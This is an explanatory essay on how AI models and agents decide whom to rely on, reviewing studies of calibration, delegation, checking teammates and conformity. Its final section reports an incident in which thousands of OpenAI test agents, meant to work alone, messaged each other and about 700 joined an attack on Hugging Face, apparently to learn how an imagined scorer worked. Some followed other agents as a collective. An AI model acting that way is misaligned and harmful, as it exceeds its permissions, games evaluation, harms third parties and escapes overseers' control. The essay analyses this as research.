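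Labels also matter when models choose between human and machine advice. *Human aversion?* (2025) measures how much weight a model gives to each of two predictions when one is labelled human and the other machine, when both are labelled machine, and when neither is labelled. The unlabelled pairs provide a baseline for measuring the labels' effect. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares whom models say they trust when asked directly with whom they choose after seeing both advisers' past performance, and finds their biases inconsistent. As with the preference questionnaires, the models' choices are better evidence than their stated answers. If a model has seen two advisers' records on the same kind of question, the label "algorithm" should have very little effect on its choice.

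### Knowing when help is worth having

Like the overconfident machine in the off-switch game, an agent that overestimates its own ability will undervalue help. The repair agent's threshold of 0.8 for relying on a reviewer is based on a value of 70 for doing the review alone. If the agent is worse at reviewing than it thinks, and doing the review alone is really worth 40, the correct threshold is (40 + 50)/(100 + 50), or 0.6. The agent will then turn away a reviewer with a 0.7 chance of success, even though it should rely on that reviewer.

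Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models could estimate quite accurately whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were right, when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the models' stated probabilities were less accurate on those tasks.

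*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) tested how well models predict whether they will succeed at whole tasks, and found every model overconfident. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though the Claude models did show improvement. On tasks with many steps, several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked. After failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions about which tasks to attempt, while others did not.

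Barkan found that all the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but they chose badly because those estimates were too high. If this also holds for decisions about getting help, a model that refuses help it needs may still be responding to how useful it expects the help to be. Relying badly, or failing to rely when it should, would not show that the model is unable to rely on others.

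*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence affects what models do. *Nudgeability* (2026) argues that reasoning models follow signals of confidence without tracking their own competence. The two papers could both be right, although they seem to disagree, because a model's confidence can affect its behavior even when that confidence is inaccurate. To find out whether an agent asks for help because it expects to fail, an investigator could change the difficulty of the task without changing how difficult it looks, and then do the reverse.

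### Delegating because of an instruction or a habit

Many AI agents can now start other agents and give them part of a job. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an instruction can completely determine whether they do. Six models did each of five tasks that involved reading a body of material, 20 times with an instruction to use other agents and 20 times with an instruction to work alone. The prompts were otherwise identical. The models delegated in all 600 runs where they were told to use other agents and in none of the runs where they were told to work alone.

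These runs can't show whether the models thought delegation useful. The runs to study are those with ordinary prompts that left the decision open, where Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 sometimes delegated and sometimes didn't. Researchers could vary the amount of reading from two pages to two thousand and see whether delegation becomes more common only when one agent can't easily manage the reading alone.

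*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) includes a delegation experiment in which a model repeatedly chooses which of two peers should answer a sum, having seen how many sums each has got right. The prompt reminds the model to balance using the more accurate peer with trying the less familiar one, so a model that does this may just be following the reminder. The sums are also as easy as 10 + 32, which GPT-5 hardly needs help with. The experiment can still show how models explore when told to, but a better test of reliance would leave out the reminder and give the model the option of answering the sum itself.

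Developers also train models to delegate. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a full method for this, including the training data. It argues that because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, it does better on a long research job if it gives parts of the work to other agents and gets back short results. The model might learn to delegate when it is running out of room for text, or whenever a job looks like research. Adams and Dickinson's rats were trained too, so we can't tell which the model has learned just from knowing that training produced the behaviour.

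Delegation often doesn't help, so it matters which the model learned. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of delegating with having one model do the work, and found no consistent gain in accuracy. When a question concerned events after the delegating model's training data ended, delegation could substantially reduce accuracy, while the same model did much better by using search tools directly. The delegating model sometimes distorted the question when passing it on, and information was sometimes lost between agents. A model that delegated for a purpose should learn from results like these to do its own searching.

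### Checking a teammate

Yujiao Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures reliance by how often an agent pays to check a teammate's work. Four agents must escape a room by giving a password made up of the answers to four puzzles. Each agent knows the answer to its own puzzle, but for the others it sees only who has endorsed an answer. In each round an agent can do nothing, pay one coin to look at a puzzle and solve it itself, or try a password. A wrong password kills the agent that tries it. If no agent tries a password, the game eliminates one at random.

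Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script so that Chen could decide when it would be wrong. She compared agents that kept a memory between games with agents on the same model that started every game without one.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory and a reliable fourth teammate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% |
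| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% |

The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash could easily be due to chance. In Chen's scoring, it also did worst whenever the fourth teammate made mistakes, and 99 per cent of its deaths happened because nobody tried a password.

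Chen argues that the other models learned whom they could count on. A model that was only saving coins would have cut its checks however the teammate performed, but after a single wrong answer in the first game, most models kept checking more than they did with a reliable teammate. However, the totals in the table include checks on all the teammates. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only about 7 per cent of its checks at the scripted teammate, or roughly 0.2 a game, so most of the drop in its checking came from checking copies of itself less. The evidence that models judged the scripted teammate in particular comes from that teammate's failures. After one early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at that teammate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3 to 28 per cent. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team instead.

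The agents never saw the wrong answer and had to infer it from conflicting endorsements or from the death of an agent that used it. This is quite good evidence that some models pass the third test, although Chen ran only five series of games per model with a reliable teammate.

One result is harder to explain as careful weighing of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57 per cent of its checks at a teammate that had failed twice in a row, but only 24 per cent when the two failures were far apart, even though the last failure was more recent in the second case. Chen suggests that the models carry a compressed story about each partner, and that two failures in a row make a better story. The models may have learned this tendency from human writing, or they may have taken two failures in a row as a sign that something had broken.

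Chen didn't vary the agent's goal or the consequences of a mistake. If a wrong password became harmless, an agent that checks in order to survive should stop paying for checks, even when it has strong reason to doubt a teammate. A model that checks because characters in stories check unreliable people would probably keep checking.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) comes closer to testing usefulness directly. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about imperfect partners, such as whether to delegate, test, assist or take over. The prompt states how the partners behave and what everything costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice for each decision. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, making the best choice in all three decisions in 314 scenarios (96.9 per cent). Qwen3.8 27B scored lowest, at 56.5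 per cent.

In a further 36 pairs of cases, Chu and Huang changed the partner's history or the rules that produced it. The best choice changed in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed their choices in exactly those 31 pairs, but they didn't always change to the best option. In one pair, the cheapest course was to keep a partner's ordinary contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet bought too much protection both times, choosing the performance contract after the success and a still more expensive guarantee after the failure.

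Models also paid for tests that couldn't help them. In 17 scenarios, neither available test could lower later costs, yet Sonnet bought one in 15 of them and Gemini in 12. An agent that tests its partners to make better decisions would have no reason to buy these tests. Learning from text in which careful people double-check things, or training that rewarded checking, would better explain the purchases.

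Sonnet's choices in seven matched pairs of scenarios were another sign of this. In these scenarios, it was worth giving something up at first to learn about a partner. Sonnet did so all seven times when it could buy an audit, but took the immediate saving all seven times when it could learn only by dividing the work so that each partner's result would be visible. The two scenarios in each pair also differed in the timing of the feedback and the actions available, so the word "audit" may not fully explain the difference. Giving the audit a neutral name would test how much the word matters.

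GPT-5.6 Sol's results are hard to explain in the same way. The costs were arbitrary, the prompt didn't say which option to pick, and a general habit of checking or delegating would have failed in many of the scenarios. Sol seems to have worked out how useful each partner would be. But the goal was always to keep costs down, so the results don't show whether Sol's choices would change with its goal. Someone can also work out whom to rely on purely as an exercise, without then relying on anyone. A harder test would have an agent decide whom to rely on in the middle of a long task, without being given a list of options and their costs.

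### Accepting a wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer about 32 per cent of the time. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a similar effect in 23 open-weight models. When everyone else in a group gave the same wrong answer, the models gave up their own correct answer on 22.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 71.0 per cent of fact-recall questions.

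Agreement can be very good evidence, so following it need not be the blind deference it looks like. Suppose seven peers answer a question with four options, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right and a 10 per cent chance of giving any particular wrong answer. All seven are 7^7, or about 820,000, times more likely to choose C if it is right than if it isn't. If they do, even a model that was 99 per cent sure of another answer should switch to C. But if the seven are copies that always answer alike, their agreement is only as strong as a single answer, which is 7 times more likely to be C if C is right. A model that was 90 per cent sure of another answer should then keep it.

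An agent that evaluates its peers should care whether they are independent. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) argues that how much models conform depends on who they think their peers are, and that they trust their own kind. If so, they may be ignoring independence in an especially bad way, since models of the same kind are the most likely to share an error.

Other findings also count against the view that models carefully evaluate whom to rely on. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that wrong peers were better at misleading models that had been right than right peers were at correcting models that had been wrong. One would expect the opposite if models held more firmly to answers they had better grounds for. The paper also found that a label giving a peer authority drew models towards that peer's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sun and colleagues, whose work Chu and Huang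 describe, found that both people and language models trust identical content more when it is labelled as human-written.

Some of this may have an even simpler explanation. In the setup of *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the model is shown a list of seven participants who each answered C, and must then immediately give its own letter. A program trained to continue text would tend to add another C to a column of Cs. To test this, an investigator could tell the model that the seven participants were answering a different question, or that they had chosen their letters by rolling dice. If the model still answered C, it wouldn't be relying on anyone's knowledge.

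Telling models to be more independent doesn't solve the problem. *Conformity Mitigations* points out that when a model has only its own answer and the group's, an instruction can make it favor one over the other more often, but can't make it favor the right one each time, so it will reject the group's right answers along with the wrong ones. To be selective, it needs information about how its peers reached their answers or how often they have been right.

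### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Over several days these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done.

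Nobody had assigned the attack. The agents' instructions allowed only one way of completing each task, but many tasks could not be completed that way. The agents came to believe that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the answer by other means. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, so if the agents had a purpose, it was directed at something that did not exist.

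METR's evidence about motive comes mainly from the agents' written reasoning. METR took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had other AI agents label the motives each one expressed, allowing more than one label per agent. Ninety-seven were labelled as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

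METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and it warned that its AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a choice. The finding that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer would hold even if a fair number of labels were wrong. The split between 60 and 30 per cent is much less reliable, because METR thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

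Some of what the agents did looks like reliance. Agents gave each other jobs and waited for the results. When one agent failed to look after a shared file, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began to sign their messages so that others could verify the sender, which suggests they cared about the quality of their evidence. But at least one agent then acted on a signature without checking it.

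But METR also reports that agents often joined whichever project was active without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task, and that many had no clear idea how the attack would help. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this further. The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Some ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances, and at least one of them reasoned that it should obey the collective. A trained habit of joining in would explain why so many agents joined so quickly about as well as a shared purpose would.

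A sealed simulation could help distinguish the two explanations. Investigators could convince half of the agents that no scorer would read their records. Those agents should lose interest if they had been cooperating to learn about the scorer, but continue if they had been joining in out of habit. METR couldn't run this test on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. The incident itself provides only weak evidence. One agent that had organised much of the earlier work asked others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own task. They found none, and the organiser seems to have lost interest in the attack. But its record stops soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.
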